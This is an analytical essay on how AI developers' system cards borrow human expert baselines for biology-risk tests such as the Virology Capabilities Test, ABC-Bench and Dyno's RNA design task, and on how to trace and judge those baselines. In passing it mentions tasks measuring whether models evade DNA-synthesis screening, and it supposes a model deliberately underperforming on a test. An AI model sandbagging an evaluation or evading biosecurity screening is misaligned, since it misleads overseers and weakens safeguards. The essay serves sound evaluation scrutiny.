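The RNA design test from Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has a much better description of its human baseline. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but aren't told what the score measures. They have to find the pattern, predict the scores of other sequences, and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the sequences, so models can't have seen them in training.

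Anthropic introduced the test in its April card and repeated the description in its June and September cards. In all three, it reports that Dyno had evaluated 57 people "drawn from the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market since 2018" (specialists in machine learning for biology). It also gives the instructions they received about time, the two measures Dyno used and the human scores that count as notable. Readers can find these facts in any one of the cards, in line with STREAM.

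Several facts are still missing:

| Given in the cards | Missing from the cards |
|---|---|
| 57 participants | How many took the test in each year |
| "Leading edge" of the US labor market | Degrees, experience, and how Dyno chose them |
| Told to spend no more than two to three hours | How long they actually spent |
| Same grading rubric as the models | What computers and software they had |
| Evaluated since 2018 | Whether they could use AI tools, and from when |
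| Scored on prediction and on best design | What they stood to gain from a good score |

Anthropic at one point calls the participants "human candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the test to assess job applicants. If so, the participants had a strong reason to try hard, unlike the evaluators who skipped FutureHouse's Cloning Scenarios. Applicants also have a reason to exceed a time limit that nobody enforces. An applicant who spent six hours and reported three would raise the human baseline and make the models look weaker.

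The test dates matter because AI tools changed a lot between them. If participants were spread evenly from 2018 to early 2026, about 23 of the 57 took the test after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They may have used a chatbot to write their analysis code, unless Dyno prohibited it. Software for modeling biological sequences also improved, so even without a chatbot, a participant in 2025 could have had better tools than one in 2018.

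If later participants used AI, they probably scored higher and now make up much of the top quarter. The 75th percentile would then partly reflect what people can do with AI help, and a model that beats it would be further ahead of unaided specialists than it appears in the cards. If Dyno banned AI tools, the comparison is simpler. Dyno could resolve this by publishing the scores by year or computing the benchmarks separately for people who took the test before 2023. Percentiles from that earlier group of about 34 people would be less precise but much easier to interpret.

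### How high the two benchmarks are

Anthropic sets two benchmarks of notable capability for the RNA test. A model passes the lower one if the mean of its eight attempts beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher one if that mean beats the best participant. All three Mythos models passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them passed the higher one.

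The 75th percentile of 57 people is about the 15th-best score. Because the sample is small, the true 75th percentile of the group that Dyno drew from could plausibly be anywhere from the 9th-best to the 22nd-best score. A model just above the benchmark might therefore be just inside the top two-fifths of that group or well into the top fifth. This matters less for prediction, because the Mythos models also beat the 90th-percentile participant.

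The higher benchmark is much stricter. If human scores are normally distributed, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 57 people will typically be about 2.3 above it. A model's average attempt has to match a score that one person may have reached only on an unusually good day. The higher benchmark is therefore a demanding test of whether a model reliably outperforms the whole group, but a poor definition of "expert level".

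Anthropic also reports when a single attempt beats the best participant. One attempt by Mythos 5 did so on design, and Anthropic reports the same for one attempt by Mythos 5.1 on prediction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that a model's attempts were no better than those of a randomly chosen participant. The best of 65 results, eight from the model and 57 from people, would still belong to the model with a probability of

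8/65 ≈ 12%.

Four such models make 32 attempts in total, which raises the probability to 32/89, or about 36%. Anthropic avoids this problem by using the mean for its formal benchmarks.

In all three cards Anthropic concludes that its model matches the "top" performers in the US labor market. "Top quartile of the 57 people Dyno tested" would be more accurate, and a chart caption in the April card comes close to this wording. The wider claim depends on how well those 57 people represent the labor market, and the sample could include only people who had dealt with Dyno.

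### Who had more to work with

People had two to three hours, including time spent thinking and typing. Models had two hours, which seems to cover only the time their tools were running. The models also had a graphics processor and a standard set of scientific software. Participants may have had less computing power if they worked on their own laptops.

The ratio is different when measured by cost. The models could use up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. A specialist paid $100 an hour would cost $200 to $300 for the same task, or 5 to 7.5 times as much. If someone picks the best of a model's eight attempts, the model has had up to 16 hours of tool time, compared with three hours for a person.

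Anyone who claims that people had several times the model's resources, or the reverse, has to specify which resource they mean. Anthropic asks whether a model can do what a good specialist does in an afternoon, and for that question it is most sensible to compare people and models given similar working time. The cards give enough detail for readers to judge that comparison.

Anthropic is also careful about how it uses the old scores. In June it began reporting how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all its designs, two new measures that separate recent models better. But it kept the benchmarks on the original measures, for consistency with earlier cards and "parity with the way human performance was incentivized and evaluated".

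A small example shows why this was right. Suppose a participant knows that only the best design counts, and submits one that scores 0.9 and nine risky ones that score around 0.3. A model submits ten designs that all score 0.6. The person wins by 0.9 to 0.6 on the original measure but loses by around 0.3 to 0.6 on the median, despite doing exactly what the instructions rewarded.

Anthropic may have made one unfair comparison in its September card. It says there that one attempt by Mythos 5.1 beat the top human participant and earlier models on both the original prediction measure and the new one. If the comparison includes people's scores on the new measure, Anthropic judged them on something they weren't trying to maximize. The sentence is ambiguous, and no benchmark depends on it.

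The June and September cards are more plainly inconsistent about a second Dyno test, which involves predicting whether the shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Their summary tables describe a comparison with "public tools and expert baselines", but their chart captions state that no human participant baseline is available. Anthropic's benchmark is instead the score of an older protein model. "Expert baselines" could conceivably mean something other than people taking the test, but a reader who sees only the table will assume that experts took part. Anthropic probably copied the phrase from one card to the next, since it appears in both.

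### The reference scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, and it also relied on older human scores for biology. It gives more information about the people than Anthropic does for the VCT. It uses four reference scores, which look similar in a summary table but come from different statistics:

| Test | Reference score | What the score is | Who provided it |
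|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th-percentile expert | 19 PhD scientists |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert | 12 PhD experts |
| VCT | 22.1% | Average expert | 36 experts tested by SecureBio |
| A protein-prediction test | 0.60 | Judgment | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |

For the VCT, OpenAI gives the number of experts (36) and the source of their score (SecureBio), both of which are missing from Anthropic's 2026 cards. This is much better than the unsourced 40% in OpenAI's o3 report. But OpenAI doesn't describe the conditions under which the experts were tested, even for TroubleshootingBench, its own test.

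The choice of statistic affects how hard each reference score is to beat. A model has to do better than about four-fifths of the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but only better than their average on the VCT. In SecureBio's 2025 rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 37.6% put it in the 81st percentile of the virologists, so an 80th-percentile threshold for the VCT would probably be in the high 30s, some 15 points above the one OpenAI used. This estimate is rough because SecureBio ranked the model against each expert on that expert's own questions.

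In 2025, the choice of human baseline could have changed the verdict on a model. OpenAI's o1 scored 35% on the multiple-response version, well above the average virologist but perhaps below the 80th percentile. By 2026, the choice made no difference for Anthropic's models, which all scored 47% or more.

Anthropic's repeated phrase "expert baseliners (0.221)" is less informative than OpenAI's descriptions. But the 0.221 figure has kept the same meaning, while the meaning of the 54% on ProtocolQA changed when OpenAI relabeled it.

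### What a fixed human score is good for

A common defense of old baselines is that they make generations of models comparable. This is only partly true. If two models score s₁ and s₂ and the human baseline is h, the change in their lead over people is

(s₂ − h) − (s₁ − h) = s₂ − s₁.

Model generations can be compared because they take the same test under the same conditions. This comparison doesn't depend on the human score, and an arbitrary line at 0.3 would serve just as well. The human score adds a meaning for the line and a date when models crossed it. On the VCT, Anthropic's models had crossed it by early 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

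A better argument for a fixed reference is that developers can't adjust it when a model gets close. They can more easily change a threshold that isn't based on a human measurement. For example, another of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can get past DNA suppliers' screening. In April and June, a model reached the "high concern" level if it evaded all the screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In the September card, it has to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens on all methods. Anthropic doesn't explain the change where it gives the new definition. It has lost confidence in the test and plans to retire it, so the practical effect may be small, but a model could now fall short of a level it would have reached in June.

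Fresh human comparisons are also limited, because developers can rarely afford many people. In June, Anthropic reported on an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to plan the defense of a crop against a disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare experts. It also ran a five-team exercise on the same disease for Mythos 5.1, in which the specialist teams did marginally better. The exercises had too few teams to show whether the different results came from the models or the people.

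Results also stop being comparable when the tasks change. The graders in June estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In November, the corresponding figure for Mythos 5.2 was 15 days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. The November exercise used different scenarios, on bacteria-killing viruses and rare-earth metals, so the lower figures don't show that AI saved less time than in June. Only the rise from 8.4 to 15 days might reflect a difference between the models. The virologist baseline, with 36 participants and an unchanged score of 0.221, looks quite solid by comparison.

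### When models passed the score long ago

The human score of 0.221 no longer separates one new model from another, since Opus 4.8's 0.47 and Mythos 5's 0.59 are both above it. If a model would pass whether or not it was dangerous, passing is no evidence either way. Anthropic now interprets VCT scores by comparing them with those of its earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise concludes that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can hide a steady rise.

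A score below 0.221 would still be informative, because a 2026 model that scored that low would almost certainly have refused to answer, run into a technical fault or underperformed on purpose. So there is a case for keeping the VCT as a check that the testing works, much as a laboratory keeps a sample with a known result. It would help if Anthropic described it that way, because "benchmark of notable capability" suggests that a pass is noteworthy.

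Anthropic has dropped other tests once models passed the human scores. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all of its automated AI research tasks, and it kept the results only for comparison with earlier models. By September, it had stopped running the tasks. Its judgment about AI research now depends more on how staff use the model and on whether the company's progress is speeding up. Anthropic acknowledged in April that reports from internal users are "inherently subjective" and that trends are noisy. Outsiders may find this evidence harder to check than a measured score, even one that exceeds the human baseline.

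How much the age of a baseline matters also depends on the decision it informs. The VCT is relevant to whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic already treats its Mythos models as able to do this and applies safeguards accordingly, so if the 0.221 baseline is too low, the error leads to more caution. A pass on the VCT would prove very little about the harder question of whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, because the average virologist in SecureBio's study was not one. For that question, Anthropic relies instead on newer tests and experts' ratings. As of September, no expert had rated one of its models at the level of a world-leading expert.

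The virologists' scores also date from a time when it was natural to test experts without AI. This is the right comparison for measuring what AI adds to human ability, and it will remain so however many virologists adopt AI. Anthropic openly makes a similar choice in the April card, where it measures a model's help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. But the scores are out of date as a description of working virologists in late 2026, many of whom presumably use AI. A developer can avoid confusion by writing "experts without AI, tested by 2025" instead of "experts".

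The same April card reuses human results well. Anthropic had biologists write a laboratory protocol with help from different models, and included results from an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5. The card gives the size of every group and discloses that everyone had 16 hours to work, but that the earlier participants could spread them over four days instead of three. People who used Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 critical errors, while those who used the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Without the note about the extra day, a reader might have concluded that the newer model was worse.

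## Tracing the baselines behind a new report, 2026

SecureBio published far more about its human baselines in 2026 than it had before. Readers can use this material to check scores that developers report with little explanation.

### Expert scores for tasks already in use

In June, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) reported the results of 175 hours of work by human experts on tasks that Anthropic and OpenAI had cited in their model reports since 2025. ABC-Bench, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, tests agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. In Fragment Design, an agent divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can rejoin. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get such pieces past suppliers' safety checks. In Liquid Handling Robot, it programs a laboratory machine.

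The experts needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one they finished, and could use the internet but not AI. SecureBio checked for AI use by comparing their submissions with answers written by models and, for people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, by collecting screenshots.

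| Task | Experts | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

This covers nearly everything that STREAM requires and allows a rough check on how much effort the experts made. SecureBio scored 34 submissions and excluded two incomplete ones. If the 175 hours cover all 36 submissions, the experts spent an average of 4.9 hours on each task, almost all the time they had.

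The mean scores are a poor guide to how individual experts did. Liu and colleagues don't list individual results, but a reader can work out most of the Fragment Design scores from the paper's table of percentiles. A model that scored 0.75 beat seven of the 12 experts, and one that scored 0.76 beat 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. A model with a perfect 1.00 also beat only 11, so the remaining expert apparently had a perfect score too. Those five scores add up to about 4, which is the total for all 12 experts given their mean of 0.33, so the other seven must have scored zero or very close to it. These scores also reproduce the published standard error of 0.12. By the same reasoning, the bottom seven of the 13 experts on Screening Evasion averaged no more than about 0.04.

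The paper's abstract highlights that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. That was very easy to do on Fragment Design, where the median expert scored about zero. The experts' mean score of 0.33 is a stricter baseline, although hardly any of them scored near it.

Many of the experts' low scores may reflect trouble with programming more than ignorance of biology. On Fragment Design, people had to write a program that would work for any DNA sequence, while models only had to submit the pieces for the sequence they were given. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell behind most consistently in coding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally use dedicated design software, and recommend that future studies let people use their usual tools.

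SecureBio also tested the experts on earlier versions of the tasks, whose instructions gave more hints about methods. It later removed those hints because newer models did better without them, and it slightly changed the robot task's setup. SecureBio graded the experts against the instructions they had received, which was fair to them, but a developer that borrows the 0.20 baseline should add that people took an older version of the task.

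### One organization on both sides of a comparison

SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It gave four question-and-answer tests to the later of two pre-release versions and concluded that the model exceeded "all expert human scores" on them.

| Test | Content | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
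| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work on pathogens with a high potential for misuse | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | Written answers that require very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% |

SecureBio discloses one exception under a chart. The model did not beat a WCB expert who had answered only two questions. Someone can easily score 100% on two questions by luck, so this hardly weakens the result. But small sets of questions can also make experts look worse than they are, and SecureBio notes that experts often took only part of a test.

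The assessment doesn't give the number of experts on any test, but a claim to have beaten all of them is much stronger when there are more of them. Suppose a model is better than 90% of the biologists in a field. It would have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of beating all of eight randomly chosen biologists, but only about a 2% chance of beating all of 36. The VCT had 36 experts, so its result is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than nearly all such virologists at these questions. Readers can't tell how strong the evidence is from the other three tests.

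The assessment also does not specify who measured the experts. SecureBio did so for the VCT, and its 2025 article refers to "our expert virologists". It also recruited the ABC-Bench experts. SecureBio very probably measured the experts for the MBCT, the HPCT and WCB too, since it developed these tests and later developers attribute the human results to it. SecureBio's experts are thus a third-party baseline for OpenAI, but SecureBio also made the tests and ran the model.

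SecureBio knows which format and questions the experts had, so the mismatches in the 2025 reports are much less likely to recur. But nobody else is in a good position to notice a faulty answer key or an unrepresentative group of experts. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the MBCT, the HPCT and WCB as non-public benchmarks. Developers with access can rerun the tests on their models, but they can't check the human scores without SecureBio's records.

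### Novices with AI against experts without it

In the February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts on the VCT and on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. The researchers work at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
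| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| MBCT | Lower than with AI | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The researchers compared the averages directly, without adjusting for differences in conditions such as the novices' longer time limit. The novices submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could have made the comparison fairer by using the answers from the first checkpoint, which would have matched the experts' half-hour limit much more closely. On the HPCT, the scores of novices with AI rose as they worked, so their ten-point lead was presumably smaller after half an hour.

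The novices' leads over the experts could also be due to chance. The novices worked on 40 HPCT questions and 60 VCT questions, with two people per question, presumably one with AI and one without. If so, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points for the novices' HPCT score and 11 for their VCT score, and both margins are larger than the leads. The gap between novices with and without AI is much wider and appeared on seven of the study's eight benchmarks, so the evidence that AI helped novices is much stronger than the evidence that it made them better than experts.

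The experts' win on the MBCT is more impressive because the novices had extra time, but less impressive because the questions were matched to the experts' specialties. The same difference in conditions can strengthen one conclusion and weaken another, so it helps to work out which group had an unfair advantage before dismissing a comparison.

### How to trace a human score

A reader can check most borrowed baselines in six steps. The order saves work because a mismatch at the second step may make the rest unnecessary.

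1. Find the original source. Follow citations until you reach the people who ran the human test, and treat every document on the way as secondhand. If a report gives no citation, search for the score together with the test's name, and try the test's maker first.
2. Match the tests. Compare the version, the number of questions, the answer format and the scoring rule, including whether refusals count as wrong answers. Question counts are useful because developers often print them and they change when a test does.
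3. Identify the people and their conditions. Look for the number of participants, their field and experience, the time limit, their tools and their pay. Later papers that reuse the same experts sometimes give details that the original left out.
4. Compare the statistics. Check whether the human score is a mean, a median, a percentile or a limit that the experts stayed under, and whether the same kind of grader marked the people and the model.
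5. Check the dates. A human score that appeared in print before the release date of the test version must come from an earlier version, unless someone has since measured it again.
6. Ask what depends on the number. Work out how wrong the human score would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether the developer's decision would change with it.

### Where Beam's human scores come from

Reflection, a company that lets anyone download its models, released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Section 7.3.1 of the *Beam Model Technical Report* is a good example for testing the procedure because it covers four SecureBio tests and discloses more about them than many reports do. Beam outscored the human reference on all four.

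| Test | Version | Beam | Human reference | Reflection's description of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | August 2025, 200 questions | 48.5% | 33% | Above the median of expert biologists |
| WCB | February 2026, 96 questions | 37.9% | 14% | Above the mean of PhD-level biologists |
| VCT-V2, text only | July 2026, 107 of 279 questions | 52% | 21.1% | The experts' accuracy on this subset |
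| HPCT | July 2026, 100 questions | 61% | 31% | Above the median of expert biologists |

VCT-V2 is a revised version of the VCT. Reflection left out 172 of its questions because they require images, and it warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete test.

The text credits SecureBio with the human results on the MBCT, WCB and HPCT, but not with the 21.1%, and none of the four scores has a numbered citation. In the February study, Zhang and colleagues give expert scores of 32.5% on the MBCT and 31.0% on the HPCT, so Reflection's 33% and 31% probably come from the same group of people. The 21.1% is close to SecureBio's 2025 average of 22.1% for the whole VCT, but it needs its own source because it covers a different set of questions.

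The versions are harder to match. The 31% for HPCT experts was published by February 2026, five months before the release of the test version used on Beam, so it is almost certainly a baseline reused from an earlier version. If SecureBio changed only a few questions in July, the difference hardly matters, but Reflection doesn't describe the changes.

Only 101 of the original VCT's 322 questions were text-only. VCT-V2 is smaller overall but has 107 text-only questions, so SecureBio must have added at least six, either by writing new ones or by rewriting questions that had needed an image. If the 21.1% comes from the virologists who took the original test, they can't have answered all 107 questions in their current form. SecureBio may have tested people again, or recalculated the old scores on the questions it kept. Either would be reasonable, but Reflection could have specified which in a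 sentence and didn't.

Comparing models' scores across the original and revised tests could also be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's VCT in April, and Beam scored 52% on VCT-V2. These scores don't show that the two models are equally good at virology, because GPT-5.5 answered all 322 questions of the original, most of them with images, while Beam answered 107 text questions from the revision.

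The answer format does match. Beam took the MBCT, VCT-V2 and the HPCT in the multiple-response format, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the experts' scores on such tests used the same format. Reflection counts a refusal on these tests as a wrong answer. SecureBio often reports scores with refusals removed, which can completely change the results for some models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for instance, refused over 90% of the HPCT in SecureBio's testing but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered.

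Reflection also ran two of the ABC-Bench tasks but did not borrow the experts' scores for them. This was probably wise, at least for Fragment Design, because Reflection marked the task differently. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit, and their experts averaged 0.33. Reflection counted an attempt only if it passed all four checks, and Beam passed on 82.1% of its completed attempts. Under Reflection's rule, the four experts who scored about 0.75 would have failed, and only one of the 12 would have passed, for a score of about 8%.

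### What Reflection says about the experts

Reflection calls the people who took the tests "expert biologists", "PhD-level biologists" or "experts". It says the MBCT and HPCT experts answered questions matched to their expertise, but doesn't mention matching for WCB or VCT-V2. The section doesn't give the number of experts, time limit, tools or pay for any of the tests. Under STREAM, Reflection would earn no credit for its description of the people or their conditions.

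Other sources fill some of these gaps. The experts who took the MBCT and the HPCT worked under the same conditions that Zhang and colleagues report for the VCT experts, including internet access and at most half an hour per question. Beam had no internet access or other tools on the four tests, so in this respect the comparison favored the people. Neither the February study nor SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment gives the number of experts for the MBCT or the HPCT.

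The WCB baseline remains the least documented. WCB questions call for written answers, so the account of the multiple-response tests may not apply to its experts. The novices in the February study had up to six hours for a WCB task, which could contain several related questions. If the PhD biologists had only half an hour, they would have been at a serious disadvantage on questions this specialized, and the 14% would be a poor measure of what they could do with several hours.

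### Means, medians and a jury of models

Three of Reflection's human references, those for MBCT, HPCT and WCB, are upper limits on the experts' scores. For MBCT, the report states that a score of 33% exceeds the expert median, so Beam's lead over the median is larger than the 15.5 points Reflection reports. But in its findings, Reflection treats the limits as the experts' actual scores, and most people who quote the section will do the same.

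The limits refer to the median on the MBCT and the HPCT but to the mean on WCB. For VCT-V2, Reflection doesn't name a statistic. The mean and median are close in many groups, but they can be far apart when most people fail a hard task completely and a few nearly succeed, as with the ABC-Bench experts. With a mean below 14%, WCB might be another such test, and the median biologist could have scored close to zero. So the table doesn't show that biologists find WCB about twice as hard as the MBCT.

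Zhang and colleagues describe their comparison of experts and novices as one of mean scores, but their HPCT and MBCT figures, 31.0% and 32.5%, are almost the same as Reflection's limits on the median. The mean and median may be close for these experts, or somebody may have changed the label while copying the number, as seems to have happened to OpenAI's 54% on ProtocolQA. SecureBio could settle this by publishing both statistics.

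Beam's and the biologists' answers on WCB may also have been graded differently. Reflection used a jury of three AI models, which compared each answer with an expert-written rubric and decided by majority vote. Reflection does not report that this jury also graded the biologists' answers, and it probably did not, because Reflection cites the human result from SecureBio's own evaluation. If the jury was more lenient than the biologists' graders, Beam's lead is inflated.

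The size of that effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that the jury accepts every answer SecureBio's graders would accept, plus a fraction f of the answers they would reject. If Beam's score under SecureBio's grading is q, then

0.379 = q + (1 − q)f.

If the jury accepts 10% of the answers that SecureBio would reject, q is 31%, still more than twice the biologists' score. For q to fall to 14%, the jury would have to accept 28% of those answers. A jury that lenient would be badly flawed, but a reader would need a sample of answers graded by both methods to rule it out.

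### How wrong the human scores would have to be

Beam's own scores are uncertain because each test is a limited sample of the questions that SecureBio could have asked. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For VCT-V2, this gives

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/107) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 percentage points in either direction. Reflection ran every test three times, which reduces the noise from one run to the next. But Beam saw the same 107 questions each time, so the calculation should not treat them as 321 separate questions.

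| Test | Beam's lead, in points | Margin of error on Beam's score, in points | Human score needed to draw level with Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 15.5 | ±6.9 | 1.5 times the published reference |
| WCB | 23.9 | ±9.7 | 2.7 times |
| VCT-V2, text only | 30.9 | ±9.5 | 2.5 times |
| HPCT | 30 | ±9.6 | 2.0 times |

The margin of error for WCB is probably too small, because its 96 questions belong to 46 scenarios and one mistake about a scenario may lead a model to get several questions wrong. Counting each scenario as a single question would make the margin 14 points, still well below the lead.

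On VCT-V2 and the HPCT, the experts would have to score at least twice as high to match Beam. A slightly different set of questions is very unlikely to raise their scores that much. Much more time might, but nobody has published a test of how much these experts improve with several hours. The claim that Beam beat the typical expert under the test conditions therefore holds on both tests.

Beam's lead on MBCT is the most fragile, and the unreported number of experts matters most there. Suppose the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten experts, the standard error of their median would be about six points, and Beam's lead would be a fairly convincing 2.2 times the combined standard error of the two scores. With five, it would be 1.7 times, which falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

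Comparing Beam with the 80th-percentile expert instead of the average could also change the conclusion on the MBCT. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile for two of its own biology tests. On the original VCT, an 80th-percentile expert would probably have scored about 15 points above the average. If the MBCT experts' scores were similarly spread out, their 80th percentile would be around 48%, effectively a tie with Beam's 48.5%. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every MBCT expert, but GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, so some of those experts could have scored higher than Beam.

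### What Reflection's decision depends on

Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", which means the model adds no material threat relative to comparable models that anyone can download. Reflection could have reached this rating by the same reasoning even if every human score in the section were wrong, because it compared Beam with 12 other such models. Beam came eighth on the MBCT and WCB, tied for third on VCT-V2, and came first on the HPCT by less than a point. All 13 models beat the human reference on the HPCT, and the lowest MBCT score was 43.2%, ten points above the human reference.

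The rating therefore depends on the choice of other models and on the assumption that a small addition to what they can do is acceptable. McCaslin and colleagues' warning about comparisons with earlier models applies here too, because small increases in capability can add up. Readers worried about this will learn more from how all 13 models compare with people than from Beam's rank among them, so the human scores should be better documented.

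Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background. Half used Beam and half used another downloadable model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a difficult virology task within five hours. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The trial had no group without AI, which would normally make it impossible to measure how much the models helped. The zeros are still informative because an unaided group could not have scored lower. But one Kimi user scored 56, and without knowing how such people do on their own, nobody can tell how much of that result was due to the model.

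Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was small and its results were not statistically significant. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

People who quote Beam's scores for other purposes may depend on the human numbers much more than Reflection does. A headline that Beam "doubles expert performance" on the HPCT would depend entirely on the 31% figure. It would be more accurate to say that Beam scored 61% on the July 2026 test, while the median biologist, working without AI and with no more than half an hour per question, scored below 31% on questions from their own specialty, probably from an earlier version of the test.
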